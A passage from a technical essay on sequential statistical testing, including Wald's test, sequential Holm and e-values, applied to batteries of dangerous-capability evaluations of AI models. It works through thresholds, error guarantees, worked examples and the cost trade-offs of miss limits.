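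The miss limit is 0.21% rather than 0.2% because Wald's formulas assume that the score stops exactly on a boundary. In practice, a success can carry the score well past it. A stream with two successes in seven trials favours p1 by 6.8 to 1, and a success on the eighth trial raises that to 27 to 1, although 25 to 1 would have been enough. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that software packages use Wald's formulas even though the formulas guarantee neither error rate exactly. The formulas do guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α/(1 − β), a miss rate of at most β/(1 − α), and a sum of at most α + β.

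A tester who wants both limits to hold strictly can use A = ln β and B = ln(1/α) instead. In this example, the lower boundary moves from −6.17 to −6.21 and the upper one hardly changes. A stream with no successes then clears after 37 trials instead of 36. Fischer and Ramdas recover some of the evidence lost to overshoot by enlarging each step of the likelihood ratio as far as the error limit allows and capping the ratio at the boundary. Their method requires an error level fixed in advance, so it does not carry over directly to Holm's procedure, which applies several levels to the same score.

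### How long does one stream take?

The test's average length is roughly the average final score divided by the average change per trial, according to the formulas in *Sequential probability ratio test* from the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. At a true rate of 5%, the score falls by an average of 0.094 per trial, and the test takes about 62 trials. At 20%, the score rises by an average of 0.140 per trial, and the test takes about 23. These figures ignore overshoot, so the real averages are a few trials higher. A fixed-length test needs about 100 trials for similar error rates.

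Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low as these needs fewer trials on average, either at p0 or at p1. The result does not extend to the rates in between. At a true rate of about 11%, the effects of successes and failures on the score cancel out on average, so the score has no trend and reaches a boundary only by chance. By a rough calculation, that takes 80 to 100 trials on average, and an individual stream can run much longer. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, a sequential test may even need more trials than a fixed one at such rates. The tester then runs the most trials on a model for which neither verdict would count as an error.

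### Earlier ways of combining the streams

The sequential Bonferroni procedure is the simplest way to extend Wald's test to a battery. It gives each of the k streams an equal share of both limits. With α = 20%, β = 1% and five capabilities, each stream gets 4% and 0.2%, the figures in the example above. The tester stops each stream at its own boundary. By Boole's inequality, the familywise error rates then stay within 20% and 1%, apart from the small error in Wald's approximation.

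*Multiple Testing in Sequential and Non-Sequential Clinical Trials* (Barón, 2026) describes a shortcut that stops all testing at the first verdict and accepts all the remaining null hypotheses. This limits false alarms but not misses. If a model quickly showed a cyberattack capability, a tester following this rule would flag that capability after a few trials and clear the model of a biological weapons capability based on the same few trials.

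Bartroff and Lai added Holm's thresholds, which relax after each rejection. The tester samples all undecided streams until the evidence against at least one null hypothesis meets the threshold for α divided by the number of undecided streams. The tester rejects the hypothesis with the strongest evidence against it, checks the next strongest at α divided by one fewer stream, and continues until a stream falls short. The tester then resumes sampling the remaining streams. The proof is the same as Holm's, except that it considers whether the evidence crosses the threshold at any permitted look, instead of whether a single p-value does.

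The procedure lets the tester accept any null hypothesis at any time, since accepting one can't cause a false rejection. If the null hypothesis is that a capability is absent, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a tester who runs out of time can clear every undecided capability without breaking it. If the null hypothesis is instead that the capability is present, the procedure limits misses, and a tester who runs out of time flags whatever is left. That would suit a short deadline, but nothing would limit the false alarms.

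Bartroff and Song's sequential Holm procedure replaces the free choice with a rule that has one set of thresholds for clearing and another for flagging. Each set relaxes as verdicts of its kind accumulate.

### The procedure and its thresholds

The tester needs k clearing thresholds, A₁ to Aₖ, and k flagging thresholds, B₁ to Bₖ, with the strictest of each kind first. At the start, no capability has a verdict.

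1. Run one trial at a time on every undecided capability. Stop when at least one score has fallen to the current clearing threshold or risen to the current flagging threshold. After a clears, the current clearing threshold is the one numbered a + 1. After r flags, the current flagging threshold is the one numbered r + 1.
2. Rank the undecided capabilities by score.
3. If the lowest score is at or below the current clearing threshold, clear that capability. Compare the next lowest with the next clearing threshold, and go on until a score fails.
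4. If the highest score is at or above the current flagging threshold, flag that capability. Compare the next highest with the next flagging threshold, and go on until a score fails.
5. Run no more trials on the capabilities that now have a verdict. If any others remain, return to step 1.

No score can meet both a clearing threshold and a flagging threshold, because the clearing thresholds are negative and the flagging thresholds are positive. The tester can break ties in any way. With minor changes to the procedure, Bartroff and Song also let the tester check the scores after each batch of trials rather than after every trial.

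Their formulas for the thresholds adapt Wald's. For the threshold numbered s, let m = k − s + 1. Then

Aₛ = ln(β / (m(1 − αₛ))), Bₛ = ln(m(1 − βₛ) / α),

where αₛ = α(m − β) / (m(k − β)) and βₛ = β(m − α) / (m(k − α)).

The small corrections αₛ and βₛ keep the boundaries consistent with Wald's approximation when one boundary has relaxed and the other has not. The thresholds depend mainly on m, which falls from k to 1 as verdicts accumulate, just as the divisor does in Holm's original procedure. Without the corrections, the thresholds are ln(β/m) and ln(m/α), and the error limits hold strictly. With α = 20%, β = 1% and five capabilities, the formulas with the corrections give these thresholds.

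| Verdicts of the same kind so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear at or below | −6.17 | −5.95 | −5.66 | −5.26 | −4.56 |
| Evidence for p0 over p1 | 480 to 1 | 384 to 1 | 288 to 1 | 192 to 1 | 96 to 1 |
| Flag at or above | 3.22 | 2.99 | 2.71 | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Evidence for p1 over p0 | 25 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 15 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The threshold formulas don't include p0 or p1, so capabilities with different rates can share the same thresholds. The rates affect only how fast the scores move. If the tester lowered the dangerous rate for biological weapons from 20% to 10%, a failure would subtract 0.054 from the score instead of 0.172. A stream with no successes would then need 115 trials instead of 36 to reach −6.17.

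Some evaluations produce measurements rather than successes and failures. For measurements that follow a normal distribution with unknown variance, Bartroff and Song give a sequential version of Student's t-test. They also give a test of whether one success rate exceeds another by at least a chosen margin, which a developer could use to compare a new model with an older one. Scores from different kinds of test may not be on the same scale, so the procedure first converts each score to a common scale that records which thresholds it has passed. Bartroff and Song generally recommend finding the thresholds for these tests by simulation.

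Their printed example contains a mistake that could mislead anyone checking a program against it. The example has three streams with p0 = 40% and p1 = 60%, and the text gives both error limits as 25%. Equal limits always produce clearing and flagging thresholds that are symmetric around zero, but the printed thresholds begin at −2.34 and 1.93, which match α = 40% and β = 25%. With both limits at 25%, the first thresholds would be −2.40 and 2.40, and the two streams that stop at trial 7 with scores of 2.03 would have continued. The mistake doesn't affect the theorem, and neither does the misprint in their definition of the miss rate.

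The example still shows how quickly flags on some streams can lead to flags on others. In one of its three runs, the tester flags two streams at trial 7, which lowers the flagging threshold to 0.86. The third stream's score of 1.22 would have been too low without those two flags, but it is above the new threshold, so the tester now flags that stream too.

### Five streams from start to finish

In the following invented battery, p0 is 5%, p1 is 20%, and the error limits come from the table of thresholds. The model succeeds at cyberattack on trials 2, 5 and 8, and at AI research only on trial 3. It never succeeds at biological weapons, sabotage or manipulation.

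| Trials so far | Cyberattack | AI research | Each of the other three | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.91 | 0.36 | −1.20 | none |
| 8 | 3.30 | 0.18 | −1.37 | flag cyberattack |
| 35 | stopped | −4.46 | −6.01 | none |
| 36 | stopped | −4.63 | −6.19 | clear the other three |
| 39 | stopped | −5.14 | stopped | none |
| 40 | stopped | −5.32 | stopped | clear AI research |

The third success raises the cyberattack score to 3.30, above the first flagging threshold of 3.22. If that success had come one trial later, the score would have been 3.13 and the tester would have continued testing.

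At trial 36, the three streams with no successes each reach a score of −6.19. The tester compares them with −6.17, −5.95 and −5.66 in turn and clears all three. AI research ranks next, at −4.63. Clearing it requires a score of −5.26 or lower, so its trials continue. Four more failures bring its score to −5.32, and the tester clears it at trial 40.

Under the sequential Bonferroni procedure, the clearing threshold would have stayed at −6.17, and AI research would have needed 45 trials. The other verdicts would have come when they did under sequential Holm. The whole battery takes 156 trials with sequential Holm and 161 with sequential Bonferroni. With the strict thresholds, the Holm total would rise to 159, because the three streams without successes would each need one more trial.

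A capability with a true rate of 1% has a 70% chance of producing no successes in 36 trials, but one at exactly the acceptable rate of 5% has only a 16% chance, so most streams at that rate need more than 36 trials. A dangerous capability with a true rate of 20% produces no successes in 36 trials only 0.03% of the time. Most of the allowance for misses is therefore used by streams that have a few successes and then enough failures to reach a clearing threshold.

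### Why the limit on misses holds

The guarantee, which Bartroff and Song call Theorem 2.1, requires two things of each stream considered by itself.

- If the capability is absent, its score reaches the flagging threshold Bₛ before it first falls to A₁ with probability at most α/(k − s + 1).
- If the capability is present, its score falls to the clearing threshold Aₛ before it first reaches B₁ with probability at most β/(k − s + 1).

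Both conditions must hold for every s from 1 to k. Then, by the theorem, the familywise false-alarm rate is at most α and the familywise miss rate is at most β, whatever the true success rates are and however the streams depend on one another, even if two streams are exact copies. However, the threshold formulas assume that the trials within a stream are independent.

The proof for misses examines the first mistake, as Holm's proof did for false alarms. Let d be the number of dangerous capabilities in the battery, meaning those whose true rate is at least p1.

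1. Suppose the tester clears at least one dangerous capability. Consider the first one cleared, counting verdicts at the same trial in order of rank.
2. Every capability that the tester cleared earlier was not dangerous. The battery contains only k − d of those, so at most k − d clears came before.
3. The threshold for this capability was therefore no more relaxed than the one numbered k − d + 1.
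4. The score had not reached B₁ at any earlier trial. If it had, the tester would have flagged the capability then, because B₁ is the strictest flagging threshold and every stream with a higher score would have passed as well.
5. By the requirement for dangerous capabilities, the chance that a particular one does this is at most β/d.
6. There are d dangerous capabilities, so by Boole's inequality the chance that any of them does is at most d × β/d = β.

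Suppose two of the five capabilities are dangerous. The tester can clear at most three others before making a mistake, so the first dangerous one to be missed has to reach −5.26 or lower. The chance of that is about 0.5% for each dangerous capability. Wald's approximation raises the strict limit on the familywise miss rate in this battery from 1% to 1.04%, while thresholds without correction terms keep it at 1%.

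The argument for false alarms is the same with the directions reversed. *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses* gives two conditions that are sufficient to control false rejections in any sequential procedure. Applied to flags, the first is that flagging more capabilities never makes the remaining ones harder to flag. The second is that if the tester has already flagged exactly the capabilities that are present, the chance of ever flagging another is at most α. The paper checks both conditions for the flags and their counterparts for the clears, so both limits follow from one theorem.

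### Should decided streams keep running?

In 2012, Shyamal De and Michael Barón published the first procedures to limit both familywise error rates. These procedures keep every stream running until all of them can stop together. One of them, the intersection scheme, uses almost the same relaxing thresholds as the sequential Holm procedure, but all the thresholds must be met at the same trial.

In the worked battery, that would mean at least 40 trials on every capability, or 200 in total instead of 156. Testing could take even longer, because a score that has crossed a threshold can move back across it. If the model never succeeded at cyberattack again after trial 8, its cyberattack score would be −2.20 by trial 40, and the tester would have to continue testing all five capabilities.

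Barón explains that whether to drop decided streams depends on what the tester pays for. In a clinical trial, much of the cost may come from recruiting and treating a patient, and measuring one more outcome on the same patient adds little, so it makes sense to keep all the data. If each measurement has its own cost, dropping the decided streams saves money. This is usually true of AI evaluations, since a cyberattack task and a biology task are separate runs with separate computing and grading costs. An exception would be a long simulated task that tests several capabilities in one run.

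Dropping a stream also means ignoring what later trials would have shown. The cyberattack capability was flagged after three successes in eight trials, and 32 more failures would have made that flag look doubtful. The error limits already allow for such reversals, so the guarantee holds without more trials. But a tester who wants a precise estimate of the success rate, not just a verdict, needs to run more trials than the procedure requires.

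More is known about the efficiency of schemes that stop all streams together. Liu and Song prove that, for independent streams and very small error limits, several of these schemes need only a bounded number of observations more than the best possible procedure. Wald and Wolfowitz's result covers only a single stream. Bartroff and Song prove that the sequential Holm procedure stays within its error limits, but they leave open whether it is optimal. A tester can therefore rely on its guarantees, but another procedure might give the same guarantees with fewer trials.

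### Does it matter which hypothesis is the null?

When both errors are limited, the choice of null hypothesis no longer affects the verdict. If the tester presumes every capability present instead of absent, each score changes sign, α and β swap, and every clearing threshold becomes a flagging threshold of the opposite sign. The formulas give the same numbers, so the tester clears and flags the same capabilities at the same trials. MIT makes the same point about a single test.

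The battery of 50 trials per capability, in which the starting presumption changed two verdicts, shows the difference. The last two columns are for a tester who looks at the scores only once, after all 50 trials, with α = 20% and β = 1%.

| Capability | Successes in 50 | Presumed absent | Presumed present | Score | Sequential Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 2 | clear | clear | −5.48 | continue |
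| AI research | 4 | clear | flag | −2.36 | continue |
| Sabotage | 6 | clear | flag | 0.76 | continue |
| Biological weapons | 7 | flag | flag | 2.31 | continue |
| Cyberattack | 9 | flag | flag | 5.43 | flag |

AI research and sabotage, the two capabilities whose verdicts depended on the presumption, both have scores far from either threshold, so the tester doesn't have to decide about them yet. Five more failures in a row would clear manipulation. It would be cleared immediately if β were 5%, the limit in the earlier versions of the battery. One more success within the next five trials would flag biological weapons.

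A developer's view of the relative harm of the two errors now enters the procedure only through α and β. With α at 20% and β at 1%, a first flag requires evidence of 25 to 1 and a first clear requires 480 to 1. Bartroff and Song's own simulations set α at 5% and β at 20%, which makes flagging harder and clearing easier. In the battery of five, a stream with no successes would then clear after 19 trials instead of 36, and three successes in eight trials would no longer be enough for a flag. Those limits suit a clinical trial in which the main danger is approving a useless drug. A tester who used them for dangerous capabilities would be treating a false alarm as worse than a missed capability, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake.

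Kaur's rule requires evidence for safety of at least L × O to 1, where L is the loss ratio and O is the prior odds of danger. The five clearing thresholds correspond to values of L × O from 480 down to 96. At even odds, a limit of 1% therefore suits a developer who thinks a miss is roughly 100 to 500 times as harmful as a false alarm. The match can't be exact, because the evidence required to clear a capability depends on how many others the tester has already cleared, but the harm from missing it does not.

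If the developer will release the model only when every capability clears, the tester doesn't need to divide the miss limit among the streams. Each stream can use the threshold ln 0.01 = −4.61, which a stream with no successes reaches after 27 trials. The tester can also end the whole battery at the first flag, since the developer will hold the model back whatever the other streams show.

Lowering β adds fairly few trials when a model is harmless. Each tenfold reduction adds 13 or 14 trials to a stream with no successes, so a limit of 0.1% would require 50 such trials instead of 36. Lowering α mainly lengthens the streams of dangerous capabilities. For a stream with a true success rate of 20%, lowering α from 20% to 5% raises the average length from about 23 trials to about 33, by Wald's formula.

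Bartroff and Song suggest that a statistician with no firm view about the miss rate may choose whatever β gives a convenient number of trials. That is reasonable for many medical studies, where convention fixes α. For dangerous capabilities, α should be the adjustable setting instead. The public has a stake in β, so someone should fix it before testing begins, and the tester can then set α according to how many flags people have time to investigate.

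## What does early stopping save, and what does it forbid?

In Bartroff and Song's simulations, the sequential Holm procedure needed 28% to 60% fewer trials on average than Holm's original procedure, depending on the setting. They simulated 100,000 batteries in each of many settings. In the simplest settings, the streams are independent and every capability's true success rate is either p0 = 40% or p1 = 60%. Holm's original procedure doesn't limit misses, so they gave it enough trials to miss about as often as the sequential version. The table shows the average number of trials per battery.

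| Streams | Capabilities absent | Sequential Holm | Sequential Bonferroni | Holm, fixed length | De and Barón's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 63 | 67 | 126 | 97 |
| 5 | 3 | 217 | 230 | 485 | 475 |
| 10 | 8 | 480 | 533 | 1,200 | 1,145 |
| 20 | 16 | 1,130 | 1,251 | 2,860 | 3,096 |

With five streams, the saving over the fixed-length version is 55%, nearly all of it from stopping streams early. Sequential Bonferroni, which never relaxes its thresholds, cuts the total from 485 to 230. Stepping down cuts it by another 6% here, and by 5% to 15% across the settings with two or more streams. De and Barón's scheme saves almost nothing because it keeps every stream running until the slowest one is ready.

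Saving the last few percent of trials also makes misses more likely. In the five-stream battery, the tester misses at least one capability 10.5% of the time with sequential Holm and 7.7% of the time with sequential Bonferroni. Both rates are well below the 20% limit, but a tester who worries mainly about misses might prefer to run 13 more trials and use Bonferroni.

Bartroff and Song also simulated two to six streams of normally distributed measurements with correlations between −0.8 and 0.8. Sequential Holm used 28% to 57% fewer observations than the fixed-length version and 1% to 17% fewer than sequential Bonferroni. The error rates stayed within their limits. None of the simulations includes true rates between the two thresholds, where a sequential test runs longest.

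### Safe models pay for a strict miss limit

All these simulations set α at 5% and β at 20%. The next table shows what happens when misses get the stricter limit instead, using the invented battery of five with p0 = 5% and p1 = 20%. The average stream lengths come from Wald's formula with the sequential Bonferroni boundaries and, like the earlier averages from that formula, ignore overshoot.

| Familywise limits | Stream with a true rate of 5% | Stream with a true rate of 20% | Three of the first and two of the second |
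|---|---|---|---|
| α = 20%, β = 1% | 62 | 23 | 231 |
| α = 5%, β = 20% | 33 | 30 | 161 |
| α = 1%, β = 20% | 34 | 41 | 185 |

Moving from the last row to the first nearly doubles the length of a safe stream and nearly halves the length of a dangerous one. A fixed-length test with the first row's error rates needs about 100 trials per stream. Early stopping therefore saves about 77% of those trials on a dangerous stream but only 38% on a safe one, so a developer whose model is harmless waits longest for a verdict.

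To clear a capability, the tester waits for the score to fall to about ln(β), where β is the stream's share of the miss limit. On a safe stream the score falls by 0.094 per trial on average, so this takes about ln(1/β)/0.094 trials. A limit a hundred times as strict adds ln(100)/0.094, or about 49 trials, which drops to 47 after allowing for the 4% of safe streams that end in a false alarm. A dangerous stream usually ends at the upper boundary, which hardly depends on β, so the stricter limit adds almost nothing to its length.

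A model well below the acceptable rate needs fewer trials. At a true rate of 1%, the score falls by 0.156 per trial, so a stream in the first row takes about 40 trials, and the hundredfold stricter limit adds about 29.

### What limit is worth paying for?

Because the number of trials grows only logarithmically as the miss limit tightens, we can work out when a stricter limit stops being worth the extra trials. Let b be the miss limit for one stream, M the loss from a miss, c the cost of a trial, and O the prior odds of danger.

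1. If the capability is present, the expected loss from a miss is at most b × M.
2. If it is absent, the trials cost about c × ln(1/b)/0.094.
3. Lowering b by 1% of its value reduces the first cost by 0.01 × b × M and increases the second by 0.01 × c/0.094.
4. At the best limit these two changes balance, once we weight the first by the probability of danger and the second by the probability of safety. That gives O × b × M = c/0.094, or

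b = c / (0.094 × O × M).

At even odds, the tester should therefore tighten the limit until the expected loss on a dangerous stream falls to the price of about 11 trials. The table applies this rule at the same odds to a miss that costs $50 million. Its first price is the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

| Price per trial | Best miss limit for one stream | Total for five streams | Average trials for a stream at 5% |
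|---|---|---|---|
| $168 | 0.0036% | 0.018% | 103 |
| $1,000 | 0.021% | 0.11% | 85 |
| $10,000 | 0.21% | 1.1% | 61 |

At $168 a trial, the worked battery's familywise limit of 1% is far too loose for a loss of this size. Tightening each stream's limit from 0.2% to 0.0036% adds about 41 trials, or $6,900, to a safe stream, and lowers the expected loss on a dangerous stream from $100,000 to $1,800. The 1% limit makes sense if a trial costs about $10,000, which it could if each trial delays the release by an hour and a day's delay costs $240,000.

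Nobody knows M or O precisely, but the formula is still useful with rough estimates. If the tester overestimates the harm tenfold, a safe stream runs about 24 trials too long, which costs $4,000 at the lowest price. Underestimating it tenfold saves the same amount but exposes the developer to a miss rate ten times the best one. When the estimates are rough and trials are cheap, the tester should lean towards the stricter limit.

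The same reasoning applies to false alarms if we invert the odds and replace 0.094 with 0.140, the average rise per trial on a dangerous stream. At $168 a trial and even odds, as before, a false-alarm limit of 4% per stream is appropriate if a false alarm costs about $30,000. That cost is plausible if a flag only leads to further testing, but 4% is too high if a flag holds back a release.

Liu and Song draw on a different kind of rule, analysed by Lorden, that sets no error limits. The tester starts with a prior probability for every combination of present and absent capabilities. After each round of trials, the tester finds the verdicts with the smallest expected loss and stops if that loss is below the cost of another round. However low the cost of each trial, the expected total cost exceeds the lowest possible by no more than the cost of a fixed number of rounds. But this result is an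 average over the prior. If a developer starts with too low a probability of danger, the tester stops too soon, with no limit on missed capabilities.

### Looking early, running out of trials and trying again

A tester can't get these savings by checking an ordinary test more often. Suppose the tester presumes danger, calculates the p-value after every trial and clears the capability the first time the p-value is 5% or less. If the model's true rate is 20%, a single check after 50 trials would clear it in 4.8% of cases, but checking after every trial would clear it within 50 trials about 12% of the time. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking in this way is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

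A sequential boundary accounts in advance for every look at the data. With a miss limit of 5% on a single stream, a tester using the strict boundary ln 0.05 can look after every trial, and a stream with no successes clears after 18 trials. The fixed-length test needs 14, so being able to look after every trial adds four.

A tester may also run out of trials before reaching a decision on every stream. Suppose the tester can run at most 50 trials per stream in the battery with α = 20% and β = 1%, and keeps the first thresholds throughout. After 50 trials, the tester has cleared 93% of streams with a true rate of 1% but only 35% of those with a true rate of 5%. Even after 100 trials per stream, between 10% and 14% of the streams with a true rate of 5% would remain uncleared.

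The developer has to treat an undecided stream as not cleared. Running out of trials can then prevent a clear but cannot cause a miss, so the familywise miss rate stays within β. Clearing undecided streams would break this guarantee. After 50 trials, a stream with a true rate of 20% is still undecided about 13% of the time, so the miss rate for that capability would be more than sixty times the 0.2% the tester had promised. But if undecided capabilities get the same safeguards as flagged ones, α no longer limits the unnecessary safeguards. The tester should report flagged and undecided capabilities separately, so that readers can tell evidence of danger from a shortage of trials.

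Rerunning a flagged stream from the beginning also breaks the guarantee if the developer repeats it until it clears and reports only the last run. Each attempt has up to a 0.2% chance of clearing a dangerous capability, so five attempts could use up the battery's whole 1% allowance on one capability. Ten attempts raise the chance of a miss to as much as 2%, and they take only about 230 trials because dangerous streams finish quickly. With no limit on attempts, the stream will eventually clear.

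A tester who expects to need a second run can halve the miss limit for each run, which adds ln(2)/0.094, or about seven trials, to a safe stream. Continuing the old stream and keeping the evidence that led to the flag takes even fewer trials. Wald's formula for the clearing boundary doesn't quite cover this case, because it assumes that a stream stops for good when it reaches the upper boundary.

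The strict boundaries, ln β and ln(1/α), remove that assumption. If a capability is present, the chance that the data ever become 1/b times as probable at p0 as at p1 is at most b, however long the trials go on. Dividing β as Holm's procedure requires gives the battery clearing thresholds of −6.21, −5.99, −5.70, −5.30 and −4.61. The proof of the miss limit no longer needs the step about the upper boundary, so it covers a tester who keeps testing after a flag and reverses the verdict if the score falls far enough.

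In the worked battery, the tester flagged cyberattack after three successes in eight trials. Once the other four capabilities have cleared, the threshold for cyberattack is −4.61, and another 46 failures in a row would bring its score down to that level. The developer can appeal the flag without weakening the limit on misses, but new trials have to outweigh the evidence already collected. With the strict thresholds, allowing appeals adds at most one trial to each stream that has no successes.

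### When the tester chooses each task

All of this assumes that the success rate stays the same throughout a stream, as it does when the tester draws tasks at random from a large pool. But red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, choose each attempt based on the last one, so the success rate changes as the search goes on.

Zhou and colleagues study audits of this kind, in which an auditor looks for types of question that an AI system handles badly. They set up two opposing null hypotheses. The system fails the audit if the auditor rejects the hypothesis that it has no serious weak spot, and passes if the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the search will find a weak spot.

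An auditor can fail a system as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but can't pass it early. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the auditor has used up a budget of cases set in advance, a test that remains valid at every stopping time can pass sound systems no more often than the error limit would let it pass unsound ones. A search that has found nothing so far may still succeed on the next attempt. Evidence for a pass therefore starts to count only at the end of the budget, and many audits end without a conclusion.

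In their experiments, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could show that it existed with 15 to 25 cases. Audits that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed faulty systems because they rarely looked in the right place. A red team that finds a dangerous capability on the first day can likewise flag it then, but a team that finds nothing should use its whole planned budget before anyone treats that result as evidence for clearing the model. The budget has to be larger where a miss would do more harm.

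### Averaging the evidence

Holm's procedure can clear a battery sooner if the tester combines evidence across streams, and e-values let the tester do this without assuming anything about correlations. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if that hypothesis is true. When the null hypothesis is that a capability is present, the likelihood ratio in favour of p0 is an e-value. It starts at 1, and with p0 = 5% and p1 = 20%, each failure multiplies it by 1.1875 and each success divides it by 4. At a true success rate of 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1, so the expected value stays at 1. At higher success rates, the expected value falls with each trial.

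A nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 can be 100 or more at most 1% of the time. The tester can therefore clear a single capability when its e-value reaches 1/β. The average of several e-values also has an expected value of at most 1, even if the streams are copies of one another. In Vovk and Wang's e-Holm procedure, the tester applies closed testing with these averages, clearing a capability only if the average e-value of every group containing it is at least 1/β. Hartog and Lei reduce this procedure to two steps.

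1. Find all the e-values below 1/β and add up the amounts by which they fall short.
2. Clear each capability whose e-value is at least 1/β plus that total.

For example, suppose there are two capabilities and β = 1%. The model fails all 30 trials on the first and all 24 on the second, which gives e-values of 173 and 62. The second e-value is 38 below the threshold of 100, so the first must be at least 138 to clear, and it does. Equivalently, the average of the two is 118, which is above 100. To use e-values in Holm's original procedure, people usually treat their inverses as p-values. The smaller inverse is 0.0058, which is above the first threshold of 0.005, so that procedure clears neither capability.

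E-values are useful when the tester wants to stop early, but ordinary p-values can be the better choice when the number of trials is fixed in advance. If the tester had fixed the 30 and 24 trials in advance, the p-values would be 0.0012 and 0.0047, and Holm's procedure would clear both capabilities. Hartog and Lei warn that with fixed sample sizes the best e-values can be much weaker than the best p-values, and that averaging generally doesn't make up the difference.

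e-Holm can need considerably fewer trials than sequential Holm in a battery where the model never succeeds. With five such streams, e-Holm clears all five once each e-value reaches 100, which takes 27 trials per stream, compared with 37 for sequential Holm with the strict thresholds. The advantage shrinks when the model has some successes. In the worked battery, the flagged cyberattack stream has an e-value close to zero, which adds almost 100 to the e-value each other capability needs to clear. The three streams without successes clear after 33 trials each instead of 37, AI research still takes 40, and the total falls from 159 to 147.

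Hartog and Lei prove that the chance of ever wrongly clearing a capability stays within the limit, even if the tester checks after every trial and acts on a clearance that later results would have reversed. This guarantee requires each e-value to remain a fair bet given the results so far from all the streams, which it does if the true rates are fixed and no trial affects a later one. It also requires the tester to use the other streams' current e-values, not their past peaks, although peaks are nearly safe when the streams are independent and β is small.

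They also show that a tester can choose the limit after seeing the data. A miss then counts as 1 divided by the chosen limit, so 10 at a limit of 10% and 100 at 1%, and the expected count is at most 1. Holm's procedure with ordinary p-values does not guarantee this. Choosing the limit afterwards is still a bad idea for a release decision, since a developer could pick whichever limit let the model through and the public would bear the extra risk.

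### How near are these procedures to the best possible?

Song and Fellouris (2016), in *Asymptotically optimal, sequential, multiple testing procedures with prior information*, derive a lower bound on the average length of any procedure that meets both familywise limits. At α = 20% and β = 1%, their argument gives at least 34 trials for a stream with a true rate of 5% and at least 11 for one at 20%. Sequential Bonferroni averages 62 and 23 trials on the same streams. A better procedure could shorten testing, though perhaps not by the full difference, because a bound of this kind may be unattainable.

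Part of the gap comes from dividing β among five capabilities, which adds ln(5)/0.094, or about 17 trials, to a safe stream. This addition stays the same as β shrinks, so it becomes a smaller share of the growing total. Song and Fellouris prove a similar general result for independent streams that all stop together. As α and β approach zero, at any relative rates, the average length of their procedures divided by the best possible length approaches 1.

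When testers know nothing in advance about how many capabilities are present, the theorem's procedure is one of De and Barón's, closely related to the scheme that took 475 trials in the simulations. A scheme that slow can still be nearly optimal under the theorem, because it is compared only with schemes that run every stream to the end. This comparison leaves out the main source of savings when dropping a decided stream saves money.

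Liu and Song's stronger result, in which the excess over the best possible length stays bounded, also requires the ratio of α to β to stay within fixed bounds as both shrink. A tester can satisfy this condition while keeping misses a twentieth as likely as false alarms. But a tester who holds α at 20% and keeps lowering β meets the conditions of neither theorem, and the more harmful a miss would be, the more reason a tester has to do this.

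Song and Fellouris also find that knowing the exact number of capabilities present, m, roughly halves the number of trials needed when the two hypotheses are equally easy to tell apart. The tester waits for a wide enough gap between the scores of the top m streams and the rest, then flags those m. This shortcut is dangerous when testing AI models. If a developer assumes a new model has the same two dangerous capabilities as the last one, but it has gained a third, the tester flags exactly two and is certain to miss at least one.

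Correlation can shorten such tests. Dey and Bhandari (2023), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Multiple Testing Procedures under Dependence*, extend the theorems to normally distributed streams in which every pair has the same correlation. The correlation comes from noise that affects all the streams at the same moment, and this noise cancels when the tester compares one stream with another. Separate AI evaluations share little such noise. Their streams share the model's skill, which doesn't cancel in the same way.

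### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a different rule to stop evaluations early. It updates a Bayesian estimate of the success rate and ends the test when the estimate is precise enough (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). By default, it calculates a range that should contain the true rate with 97% probability. In the validation runs, testing could stop once that range was less than 5 percentage points wide.

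Pilditch tried early stopping on nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, each with about 2,000 planned trials. It would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores changed by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For tasks scored as success or failure, it would have removed between 59% and 84% of the trials.

These percentages are not comparable with the 55% in Bartroff and Song's simulations, because they are measured against a generous fixed budget and not the shortest fixed test that would suffice. Estimating a rate precisely can also take more trials than reaching a verdict. By a simple approximation, estimating a true rate of 5% to within 2.5 points at 97% confidence takes about 360 independent trials, while the sequential test clears such a stream after an average of about 62. Even a precise estimate may not give a verdict, since a range from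 17% to 21% is narrow enough to stop testing but includes the dangerous rate of 20%.

When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the range by five before checking whether to stop. For a single stream with no successes and a uniform prior, this raises the number of trials required from about 70 to about 350. The adjustment makes testers less likely to overlook a rare capability, but it does not set an upper limit on how often they do.

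If the model and the prior are right, Bayesian probabilities don't depend on when the tester stops, but the miss rate still does. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A tester who cleared capabilities whenever such a range lay below p1 could not guarantee a miss rate of 1%.

*CELEUS* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid under continuous checking. It builds them from e-values, chooses the most informative questions to grade next and uses rough predictions of the scores for ungraded questions. In experiments on language models, it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than competing methods. A tester could clear a capability as soon as the upper end of such an interval fell below p1, and the chance of a miss would stay within the interval's error rate.

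To make a claim about the wider range of tasks that the pool represents, the tester has to widen the interval by an amount that depends on the size of the pool, not the number of trials. If the tester sets aside half of a 1% error limit for this, the interval widens by about 5 percentage points at each end for a pool of 1,000 tasks. For a pool of 22, the size of OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, it widens by 37 points at each end, so no result on a pool that small could bring the upper end below 20%.

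## When do the guarantees fail?

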